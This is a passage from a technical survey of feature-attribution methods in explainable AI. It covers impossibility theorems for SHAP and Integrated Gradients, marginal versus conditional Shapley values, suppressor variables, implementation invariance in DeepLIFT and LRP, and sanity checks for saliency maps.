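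The formula gives too few queries when part of the cube lies outside the range being tested. If the response is in a corner of the range, only a tiny part of the cube lies inside, and random sampling would need about 22 million queries. A regular grid avoids this problem. With three evenly spaced values for each pixel, every point in the range is within 0.83% of a grid point in each pixel, so 59,049 queries detect every response of the required size. The published figure is therefore a fair guide to the order of magnitude for a grid, but not for random sampling, the method it describes.

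Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, however the queries are chosen, the number needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features. For twenty pixels, the same grid would need about 3.5 billion queries. Querying can still take advantage of a limit on the model's steepness, but that limit doesn't make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable.

### Results on trained networks

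Networks trained on real data might not be as bad as the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five were tabular datasets covering wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone. Three were image datasets of handwritten digits, items of clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The tabular models were small ReLU networks, and the image models were convolutional networks.

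To get the true answers, they took 20 test examples for each network and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average after increases than after decreases. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison set. They then tried to predict these answers from the attribution scores at 40 different cut-offs, using the signed score for recourse and its absolute value for spurious features.

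SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, which for the tabular data meant the average. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

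Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that models trained on tables can be quite simple, so that the slope at one point is a good guide to the model's behavior nearby. The difference would then come from the function learned rather than the data type. The experiment can't confirm this, because the image models also had a different architecture and many more features. Some of the methods were also at a disadvantage on images. LIME fitted its linear model to 100 noisy copies of each input, which is plenty for a dozen columns but very few for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. SHAP hid blocks of pixels at a time, while the test concerned single pixels, which people looking at an X-ray rarely want to know about.

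The results support the theory for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on tabular data, where local methods sometimes succeeded at the same task. The near-chance results on images are harder to interpret.

### When an explanation rules something out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* generalizes the idea that simple models are easier to explain. It measures an explanation by how far it narrows the set of models that the user thinks possible. After the user sees the prediction for one input, certain patterns of predictions on other inputs remain possible. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there is some chance that it rules out one of those patterns. The theorems concern tabular data and assume that the explanation is calculated exactly.

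| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited slopes; all polynomials | Functions with limited slopes that can't change quickly; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| A rule that holds for most inputs in a region | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
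| A rule that holds for all inputs in a region | | Trees of any depth |
| The nearest input with a different label | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The gradient can fail even for functions that are almost linear. Adding tiny wiggles to a straight line barely changes any prediction, but can change the slope at one point to almost anything. Limiting how fast the slope changes helps, and the same condition makes the claim about very local questions true. Limiting only the size of the slope doesn't help, because the slope at the input can still differ from the slope a short distance away.

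The result for additive trees is more surprising, since SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution in an additive model. But a deep enough tree can treat incomes of $50,000 and $50,001 differently, so knowing the contribution at $50,000 rules out nothing about the contribution at $50,001. Any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same classes, since a rich enough model can match each one by adjusting its behaviour in a very small region.

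Two kinds of explanation avoid the impossibility result, however deep the tree is. The first is a rule that holds without exception throughout a region, such as "everyone with an income above 40 thousand and savings above 10 thousand gets a loan", which tells the user the label of everyone in that region. The second is the nearest input with a different label, which tells the user that every closer input has the original label. Both depend on a guarantee, either that the rule has no exceptions or that no closer input has a different label. Practical search methods usually find some nearby input with a different label without proving that it is the nearest, so the user learns about only that one point.

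"Uninformative" is a technical term here, meaning that the user can exclude no pattern of predictions with certainty. Someone who thinks a credit model is unlikely to treat 50,000 and 50,001 dollars very differently can still learn a lot from a gradient or a SHAP score. The paper leaves such probabilistic reasoning to future research, and accepts that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. The result matters more when a lender gives a rejected applicant a SHAP score as grounds for a reliable conclusion. The lender should then also provide evidence that the model is simple or stable enough to support that conclusion.

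An explanation can be informative without being sufficient for anyone's purpose. It counts as informative if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a tiny neighbourhood, provided that inputs have some chance of falling there.

### Recourse against robustness

Recourse is also a problem for methods outside the complete and linear family. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats the scores as an arrow that shows a user how to change their features. A method is *recourse sensitive* if the arrow points towards a change that the user can manage and that improves the decision enough. This condition is lenient because the arrow can have any length, can point towards any such change, and can point anywhere if no such change exists. A method is *robust* if its scores change continuously with the input, so that very similar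 people get very similar advice.

Given a limit on how far users can move and a measure of benefit that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. The theorem applies when the range of possible inputs is wider than the distance a user can move. It excludes trivial cases in which no change could ever be enough or users are always satisfied already.

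Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by 1 and can move a distance of up to 2. A user below −0.75 has to move left, and a user above 0.75 has to move right. In between, both directions work. The score must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A user at that point gets no direction, even though moving either way would work. SmoothGrad, for example, gives $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$.

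They also based an example on van Erven's frustrated attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a photo if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. For a photo in which the two were equal, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced a blank map, although darkening the background would have got the photo accepted.

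Unlike the result for complete and linear methods, which applies at every input that meets its assumptions, this one causes failures near places where the best advice switches. There are several ways out:

- **A simple acceptance region.** If the inputs that the model accepts form a convex set, there is always exactly one nearest acceptable input, and the direction towards it changes smoothly. A lender that requires an income of at least 40 thousand *and* savings of at least 10 thousand has such a region.
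- **A set of options.** A method can report several directions at once, so that it never has to jump from one to another.
- **Different features.** A model that is complicated in terms of pixels may be linear in terms of something more abstract, and linear models cause no conflict.
- **Giving up robustness.** Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority where the two conflict.

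The last option can be reasonable. Suppose the lender instead accepts anyone who meets *either* threshold, and an applicant is 5 thousand short on both. They can manage a total change of 5.5 thousand, measured as a straight-line distance. Putting it all into income or all into savings would work, but an equal mixture of about 3.9 thousand of each would reach neither threshold. A slightly different applicant might rightly get different advice. This jump in advice comes from the lender's rule, and a method that smoothed it over would be less useful.

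### One ranking for many models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result about rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, for example by the average size of their SHAP scores. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking follows the order of importance in the model at hand.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced.
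- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores that add up to the prediction.

Caraker and colleagues assume that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Their four-line proof shows that no ranking of the features can then be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other. A stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, but a faithful ranking has to reverse it for one of them. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

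The argument is valid, but it would work for any property on which two models differ, so its significance depends on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order. The paper's subtitle presents this reversal as a consequence of collinearity, but correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. In the simulations of Caraker and colleagues with a correlation of 0.5, the order stopped reversing once the true effects of the two features differed by 0.2. The assumption also fails for a training procedure that always yields the same model or has a built-in preference between the features.

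The proposed solution is to allow ties by averaging importance scores over many retrained models, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores. This suits a scientist who wants to know which variables tend to matter, but not someone auditing a lender, because the lender has deployed only one of those models. Only some end-tasks, therefore, require stability.

### Reading the theorems too broadly

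Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem describes what follows when an attribution method has both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Caraker and colleagues misstate it when they write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the two properties "cannot coexist". This is an example of how easily these results can be mistaken for proof that feature attribution is impossible.

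Bilodeau and colleagues overstate their own result in a poster that describes complete and linear methods as "unrelated to counterfactual model behaviour". Whether an applicant would have had a different credit score with an income of 30 thousand is also a counterfactual question, and in the example of the two credit models, the attribution score of zero gives the correct answer. Their paper is more careful, stating that "general impossibility results are unobtainable" because most methods do identify a linear model correctly, so any such theorem has to assume a richer class of models.

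A method can also fail when the theorem doesn't cover it. Single-feature removal isn't complete, but it still gives income a score of zero in both credit models because it also compares 50 with 30. That comparison causes the failure, and dropping an axiom doesn't change it.

The proofs count against the most ambitious kind of general theory, in which one rule produces scores that people can use for any question about any model, but not against a family of methods whose settings include the end-task and what the user knows about the model. Some questions can be answered without any knowledge of the model. For example, a radiologist might ask whether a prediction would change by more than 1% if plain background replaced the watermark in the image. Single-feature removal, with the whole watermark as one feature and plain background as its baseline, gives the correct answer for every model. It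 takes two queries, one for each version of the image.

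## Correlated features and the data behind the model

Replacing a watermark with plain background shows how the model's output differs between two versions of an X-ray, but not why the watermark was there. If only one hospital prints watermarks, and that hospital treats sicker patients, the watermark carries information about disease. The model might ignore that information, or use the watermark for something else. Researchers disagree about whether a feature's influence depends only on the function the model computes or also on the world that produced the data.

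### Marginal and conditional value functions

When only the features in $S$ are present, a Shapley method has to fill in the others, and it usually averages over the data. There are two ways to do this:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The *marginal* value function draws the absent features from the whole dataset, whatever the values of the present ones. The *conditional* value function draws them only from examples that match the input on the present features. (It is the matching-examples rule that gave 11.25 to an unused feature.) If the features are independent, the two functions are the same.

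Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a very simple case where they differ. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal each other, like two columns that record the same test result. The model outputs the first and ignores the second. For the input $(1, 1)$, the values are:

| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
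|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, adding the second feature never changes the value, so its Shapley value is 0 and the first feature gets the whole increase of 1/2. In the conditional column, the second feature reveals the first. It raises the value by 1/2 if it is added before the first feature and by nothing if it is added after it, so each feature scores 1/4. If the two features agreed in only 75% of cases, the second feature, which the model doesn't use, would score 1/8, although the model would be the same.

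However, the conditional version has the advantage of giving the same scores to models that make the same predictions on every real input, whether they output the first feature, the second, or the average of the two. Marginal scores differ between these models because they depend on inputs that never occur, such as a test that is positive in one column and negative in the other.

### The algorithm's inputs and the world's features

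Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the marginal version is right. To find out what an input does to the output, one has to set that input by hand. Setting it gives no information about the other features, whereas observing a high value would be a reason to expect correlated features to be high too.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of the real person from the numbers that go into the algorithm. The two normally match, but anyone can enter a different weight and keep the same waist measurement. This is their reply to the obvious objection that nobody can change a person's weight without affecting their waist. Calculating the effect of changing an input requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not how real weights and waists are causally related. The expected output after fixing the inputs in $S$ is exactly the marginal value.

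Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then used marginal ones as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is the correct definition, and that later attempts to improve on it are a mistake.

Their causal argument is sound, but their experiments add little to it. They compared both kinds of score with the "true" contributions in linear models, which they defined as each feature's coefficient times its deviation from its average. The marginal scores were much closer, but that product is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the comparison was circular.

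### A loan, a gene and a missing column

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the right choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. They describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends marginal scores for a bank's loan decisions, because applicants want to know how the bank's model treats them. Its experiment trains a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranks each applicant's features by score, and replaces up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This test is circular in the same way as the previous one, since replacing a feature with its average lowers the log odds by exactly its marginal score.

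They recommend conditional scores for biological discovery, because a biologist looking for genes to test doesn't mind if some are missing from the fitted model. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit over each group.

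But the biologist could also change the model. Chen and colleagues fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, and found that its marginal scores recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's did. They describe this approach as about as effective as conditional scores. It took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional scores took six hours. So even in their example, the purpose doesn't determine the value function unless the model class is fixed.

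In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index (BMI). BMI's marginal score was zero, but conditional scoring gave it some importance and reduced the importance of the other features. They suggest that an auditor could use conditional scores to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed, although they admit that a simple analysis of correlations might do the same job.

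An applicant can't learn from either version what would happen if they changed something in real life. A better-paid job might raise their income and also reduce their debts, which would change both inputs to the model. For this case, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a method that lets a change in one feature affect the others according to a known causal structure, then separates the direct effect on the prediction from the indirect effect through other features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions "a source of controversy".

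### Suppressor variables

So far, the disputed feature has been one that the model ignores. The opposite case is a feature that the model uses even though it says nothing about the target. Such a feature is a *suppressor variable*: it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, an earlier version of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give this example:

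$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

The first feature, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, is the target $Y$ mixed with noise, and the second, $X_2$, is the noise itself, which is independent of $Y$. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ perfectly. It gives both features the same weight, although $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$.

The function alone doesn't show which feature is the suppressor, or even whether there is one. The same model, $x_1 + x_2$, would be the best way to calculate a couple's total income from two independent salaries, and then both features would be informative.

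Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a medical case. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who they are.

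Suppose the reading is 130. After a large breakfast with $C = 100$, a healthy patient would average 125, so the reading is normal and the probability of diabetes is below 0.1%. After a small breakfast with $C = 20$, healthy patients average 93 and diabetic patients average 133, so the probability is above 99%. A good model therefore has to give $C$ a negative weight. The Shapley values for $C$ are negative for large breakfasts, which a careless reader could take as evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

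### The statistical association property

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, adopt a minimum requirement that would prevent this mistake:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ is not independent of } Y$$

This *statistical association property* only specifies which features must not get a score, not how large a score should be. Most popular methods violate it. In the example $X_1 = Y - X_2$, let $Y$ and $X_2$ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and take the input $(0, 1)$, for which the model correctly outputs 1.

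| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$, the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error after shuffling the column) | 4 | 2 |
| M-plot (average output over inputs with the same value of the feature) | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern (covariance between the feature and the output) | 1 | 0 |

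The marginal Shapley value gives all the credit to the suppressor, $x_2$. This is wrong as an account of what predicts $Y$, but it describes the function correctly, because $x_1$ is at its average and the output differs from its own average only because of $x_2$.

Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general problem with correlated Gaussian noise, where all these methods divide in the same way. LIME also involves the suppressor, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for the nearest input with a different outcome. Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation to the list of violators. Ranking the features and keeping only the top few doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) report in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that even linear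 and additive models can make suppressors look important.

M-plots and Pattern give the suppressor zero because they measure each feature's own relation to the output across the data. The conditional Shapley value uses the same data but also includes the contribution of $X_2$ when $X_1$ is already known, and $X_2$ then helps predict the output. "True to the data" is therefore a misleading name for it, since it credits features the model ignores and can also credit features unrelated to the target. The gene experiment couldn't reveal this kind of suppressor because the genes caused the simulated drug response and the response never affected the genes, whereas diabetes does affect glucose.

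Faithfulness tests based on removal have the same limitation. If $X_2$ is set to zero, the model outputs $Y - X_2$. This is 0 in half of all cases, where the classifier can only guess, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Retraining without $X_2$ doesn't help, because $X_1$ alone leaves the same cases undecided. A test that removes high-scoring features and measures the drop in accuracy would therefore give a better score to a method that highlights the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the methods and the tests share the same limitation. This is true when the aim is to find features related to $Y$, but the test is still correct about which features the model needs.

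The property has a weakness of its own, which is that features can be informative only in combination. Imagine a stairway light with two switches that is on when they are in the same position. With −1 and 1 for the positions and for off and on, $Y = X_1X_2$. If each position is equally likely, neither switch alone says anything about the light, so the property denies importance to both, even though together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe use this formula to show that one-feature-at-a-time measures are not enough. (They give the features the values 0 and 1, for which each is informative on its own, so the example needs −1 and 1.)

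### Same data, different causes

A small change to the light example shows why the model and the data alone cannot determine which features are suppressors. Let $Y$ be a secret message and $X_2$ a random key, each either −1 or 1, and let $X_1 = Y X_2$ be the coded message. Multiplying by the key again gives $Y = X_1X_2$, so the best model is the same as for the light. The data are also the same, because the same four combinations of values are equally likely in both cases. But the key is a suppressor unrelated to the message's content, while the second switch is a cause of the light. A method that receives only the model and the data must give the key and the switch the same score.

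Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, also uses a causal graph, which records which variables affect which. It replaces each change in value in the Shapley formula with

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that somebody sets the features in $S$ by hand. If somebody writes down a coded message by hand, it no longer depends on $Y$, so the key reveals nothing and scores zero. A switch set by hand still affects the light, so both switches get the same score. Breakfast scores zero in the diabetes example. In a second synthetic example, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley restored the expected positive relation.

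The method requires the causal graph, which usually takes expert knowledge, and it assumes that each feature means the same thing throughout the dataset, which is not true of a pixel. The formula also does not include the model $f$, only how the features relate to the target. Two lenders with very different models of the same outcome would therefore get the same scores, and an auditor could not use those scores to compare the lenders.

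### The case for scoring a suppressor

If a nurse enters 20 instead of 100 for breakfast, the model's diagnosis changes from healthy to diabetic. A developer deciding which entries need a second check should want a high score for breakfast. Researchers who regard suppressors as a problem accept that suppressors affect the output. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) write in their preprint, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, that suppressors can influence predictions without depending on the target. They require such dependence only for "interpretations that rely on statistical relevance".

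Haufe and colleagues answer that in $X_1 = Y - X_2$, nobody can change $X_2$ in the world without also changing $X_1$, and the two changes cancel, so the output stays the same. In the breakfast example, eating more raises the glucose reading by exactly the amount that the model subtracts. They don't think changing $X_2$ alone helps explain the model, because it produces inputs unlike any in the data. But under the distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw, the real breakfast has no effect on the diagnosis while the recorded one has a large effect, and recording errors are common enough for this to matter.

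Audits for discrimination raise the same issue. Haufe and colleagues say that a protected attribute such as sex may score highly only because the model is removing sex-related variation from another measurement, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model "uses" the attribute for prediction. An auditor enforcing a ban on any use of sex would have to count that as use, but an auditor checking whether the model predicts more disease for women than for men would not.

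*Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can get a high score purely as a suppressor, which is different from shortcut learning, where a model relies on a watermark that happens to go with one class. In its experiments, models trained on balanced data did equally well on images without the watermark. A developer who saw only the high score might retrain such a model unnecessarily.

### Defining the problem first

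Haufe and colleagues blame these confusions on researchers' habit of designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterward. The LIME paper, for instance, never specified which features a correct explanation would highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. Axioms such as the dummy axiom are useful checks, but they don't establish what a score can be used for.

The six-step programme described earlier reverses this order. A physician might want to know which measurements carry information about diabetes. The formal requirement could then include the statistical association property, and Pattern would be a candidate method. The developer worried about typing errors requires instead that a score reflect what happens when one entry changes, so a method that is correct for the physician would be incorrect for the developer.

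Haufe and colleagues accept this consequence. They expect there to be several notions of correctness, which may concern the model, its training data, a single input or some combination. But their criticism of existing methods is harsher than this position justifies, because a non-zero score for a suppressor is a false positive only if the user asked about the target. A later version of their paper appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 as *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

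### One concept or two questions

*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Shapley methods that divide credit differently between correlated features are estimating different quantities, and that this doesn't mean Shapley values have failed. The breakfast example supports this view. The developer and the physician give different answers about $C$ mostly because they are asking different questions. They wouldn't disagree about any fact about the model or the patients, and each could accept the other's answer after hearing the other's question. If influence were a single concept, one of them would have to be wrong about $C$.

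The disagreement is partly verbal, but it also matters in practice because people have to interpret these scores. Wilming and colleagues argue that people who hear that a feature is important often assume it is related to the target. If they are right, a marginal Shapley value will mislead many readers even when it is calculated correctly. Only studies of readers can show how often this happens.

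A general theory would also need different inputs for these questions. The model, baseline distribution and example in $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ are enough to answer the developer's question. They aren't always enough to identify suppressors, even if $\mu$ is the full distribution of the data, because the light and the coded message have the same $f$, $\mu$ and $x$. Identifying suppressors also requires the causal graph as an input, and nobody knows that graph for most real datasets.

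## Dependence on the model's architecture and training

The stairway light and the coded message share a function, a dataset and an input, and differ only in causes outside the model. Some researchers think $f$ also leaves out relevant facts about the model itself, because it specifies the output for every input but not how the model calculates that output or how training produced the model. If influence depends on those facts, a definition of feature attribution has to be tied to a particular architecture or learning algorithm.

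### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues take the opposite view. Their axiom of *implementation invariance* requires a method to give the same scores to any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. They argue that assigning blame for an output has nothing to do with implementation details. They add that, in practice, a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can reach different parameter values for the same function, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which values it reaches.

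Lundstrom and Razaviyayn count SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy the axiom, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) among those that don't. DeepLIFT works layer by layer, as LRP does, and Deng and colleagues write the whole family as

$$a^{(l-1)} = M^{(l)}\,a^{(l)}$$

where $a^{(l)}$ holds the scores of the units in layer $l$, and the matrix $M^{(l)}$ determines how much of each score goes to each unit in the layer before. The members of the family differ in how they choose these matrices.

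DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline, then shares out the difference in proportion to what each input contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that expose the problem:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$\text{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The expressions inside the outer brackets differ only when $x_1 < 1$, and both networks output 0 there, so the two networks compute the same function. Both output 1 at the input $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

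In $f$, the quantity inside the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1. The first feature contributes 3 to this change and the second −1, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. In $g$, both the inner quantity and the output rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions unchanged.

| Method | Scores on $f$ | Scores on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
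| Shapley value | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

A larger network could contain both of these and output $f - g$, which is always 0. DeepLIFT would give its features −0.5 and 0.5, although neither affects the output. Someone who cares about the dummy axiom therefore has a reason to care about implementation invariance too.

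The general explanation that Sundararajan and colleagues offer is slightly wrong. Ratios of finite changes do multiply along a single chain, as derivatives do, although they write that such ratios don't. The problem arises when a unit with a threshold combines several inputs, as the last ReLU does here, and it also requires the constant −1. In ReLU networks without such constants, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline and a common form of LRP both equal Gradient × Input, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and Gradient × Input depends only on the function.

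Other propagation rules can fail much worse. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts from an image network in which some regions of the input have no connection to the output. It then adds units whose effects cancel, so the network still computes the same function. One LRP rule counts only positive contributions, so it leaves out the negative ones that cancel them. After the change, it assigns nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions.

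### Propagation rules for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need their own LRP rules. In an attention layer, the new representation of each word is a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the other words, and the weights depend on the input. The rules must specify how to divide credit between the weights and the values. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and assigns all the credit to the values. AttnLRP, a later version, assigns half to each.

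*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting violates implementation invariance. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 at $(2, 3, 4)$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, equal splitting gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which is then split into 6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature 8 in either case.

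The same effect appeared in two small attention networks that had the same weights but multiplied the same matrices in different orders. The networks classified handwritten digits identically, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. Ordinary transformers apply a softmax function between the two multiplications, so their order can't be changed and the experiment can't be repeated there directly.

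For a realistic test, You and colleagues used BERT, an older transformer, on film reviews. They compared each method's scores with those from single-feature removal, which hides one word at a time. On single sentences, the correlation with removal was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. They attribute much of the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule, because bypassing it in the middle and later layers gave the scores closest to those from removal.

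This counts as error only if removal gives the right answer, and their results give reason to doubt that it does. They also deleted words cumulatively, in order of score, and measured how well each ranking separated the words that mattered from those that didn't. Removal did slightly worse than both LRP versions on single sentences (0.78, against 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.83 for AttnLRP), and much worse on long reviews (3.1, against 6.8 and 6.4). One likely reason is that removal misses repeated words, just as it misses correlated features.

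Researchers keep adding rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) introduces rules for the part of a transformer that encodes word order, and treats each input as a word paired with its position. *RelP* (2025) lists a rule for each type of transformer layer and uses these rules to find circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a task. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules to models that handle images as well as text. The matrix formula covers all of these, but researchers have to work out new matrices for each new kind of layer.

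### Why read the internals at all

One reason to use a model's internals is speed. Single-feature removal needs a run of the model for every feature, while a propagation method needs only one forward and one backward pass. Here the internals help approximate a quantity that depends only on the function the network computes, so any difference in attributions between networks that compute the same function is approximation error. Engineers can sometimes reduce this error by rewriting networks in a standard form before explaining them, for example by merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it. You et al. suggest doing something similar for whole attention blocks.

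The other reason is that the question may be about the calculation itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes an assumption behind many tests of explanations, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is false in ordinary software, where two programs can sort every list identically using different procedures. A programmer who wants to speed one up needs to know which procedure it uses.

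DeepLIFT's scores can be read as describing the network's implementation. In $g$, the first feature adds 2 to the last unit because the network has already subtracted 1. But it is hard to think of a question about the product of 2, 3 and 4 whose answer is "12 for whichever number the network multiplies separately". A method can therefore reflect the implementation without giving anyone useful information about it. *RelP* has a clearer purpose because it scores the internal components, which someone looking for a circuit wants to know about.

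### Tests with random weights and labels

Any method of explaining a model should depend on the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output down, and compares the attribution scores before and after. The second trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its scores with those of a model trained on the correct labels. If the scores hardly change, they can't help anyone debug the model or understand what it learned from the data.

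The experiments used image classifiers for photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same picture even when every weight was random. (It has a fault in the small network $f$ as well. With $x_1 = 3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 reduces the output from 2 to 0, yet guided backpropagation always gives $x_2$ a score of zero.)

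The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The maps still looked like the original image, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. The similarities persist because both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero from any model, so the outline of a white digit on a black background always shows up. That zero is correct for a comparison with a black image, and the outline misleads only readers who take it as a sign that the model has learned to recognise digits.

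Architecture also affects attributions in untrained networks. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random 3-by-3 filter. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant within uniform regions and changes at edges, so the gradient map of an untrained network looks like the output of an edge detector.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task confounds the first test. If an image contains only a digit, a good explanation of the trained model highlights the digit, but the map for a random model might too. They built tasks in which the maps for different models should differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a trained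 network, but highlighted both objects for an untrained one. In another, maps for the same image differed visibly between a model trained to recognise digits and one trained to recognise added shapes.

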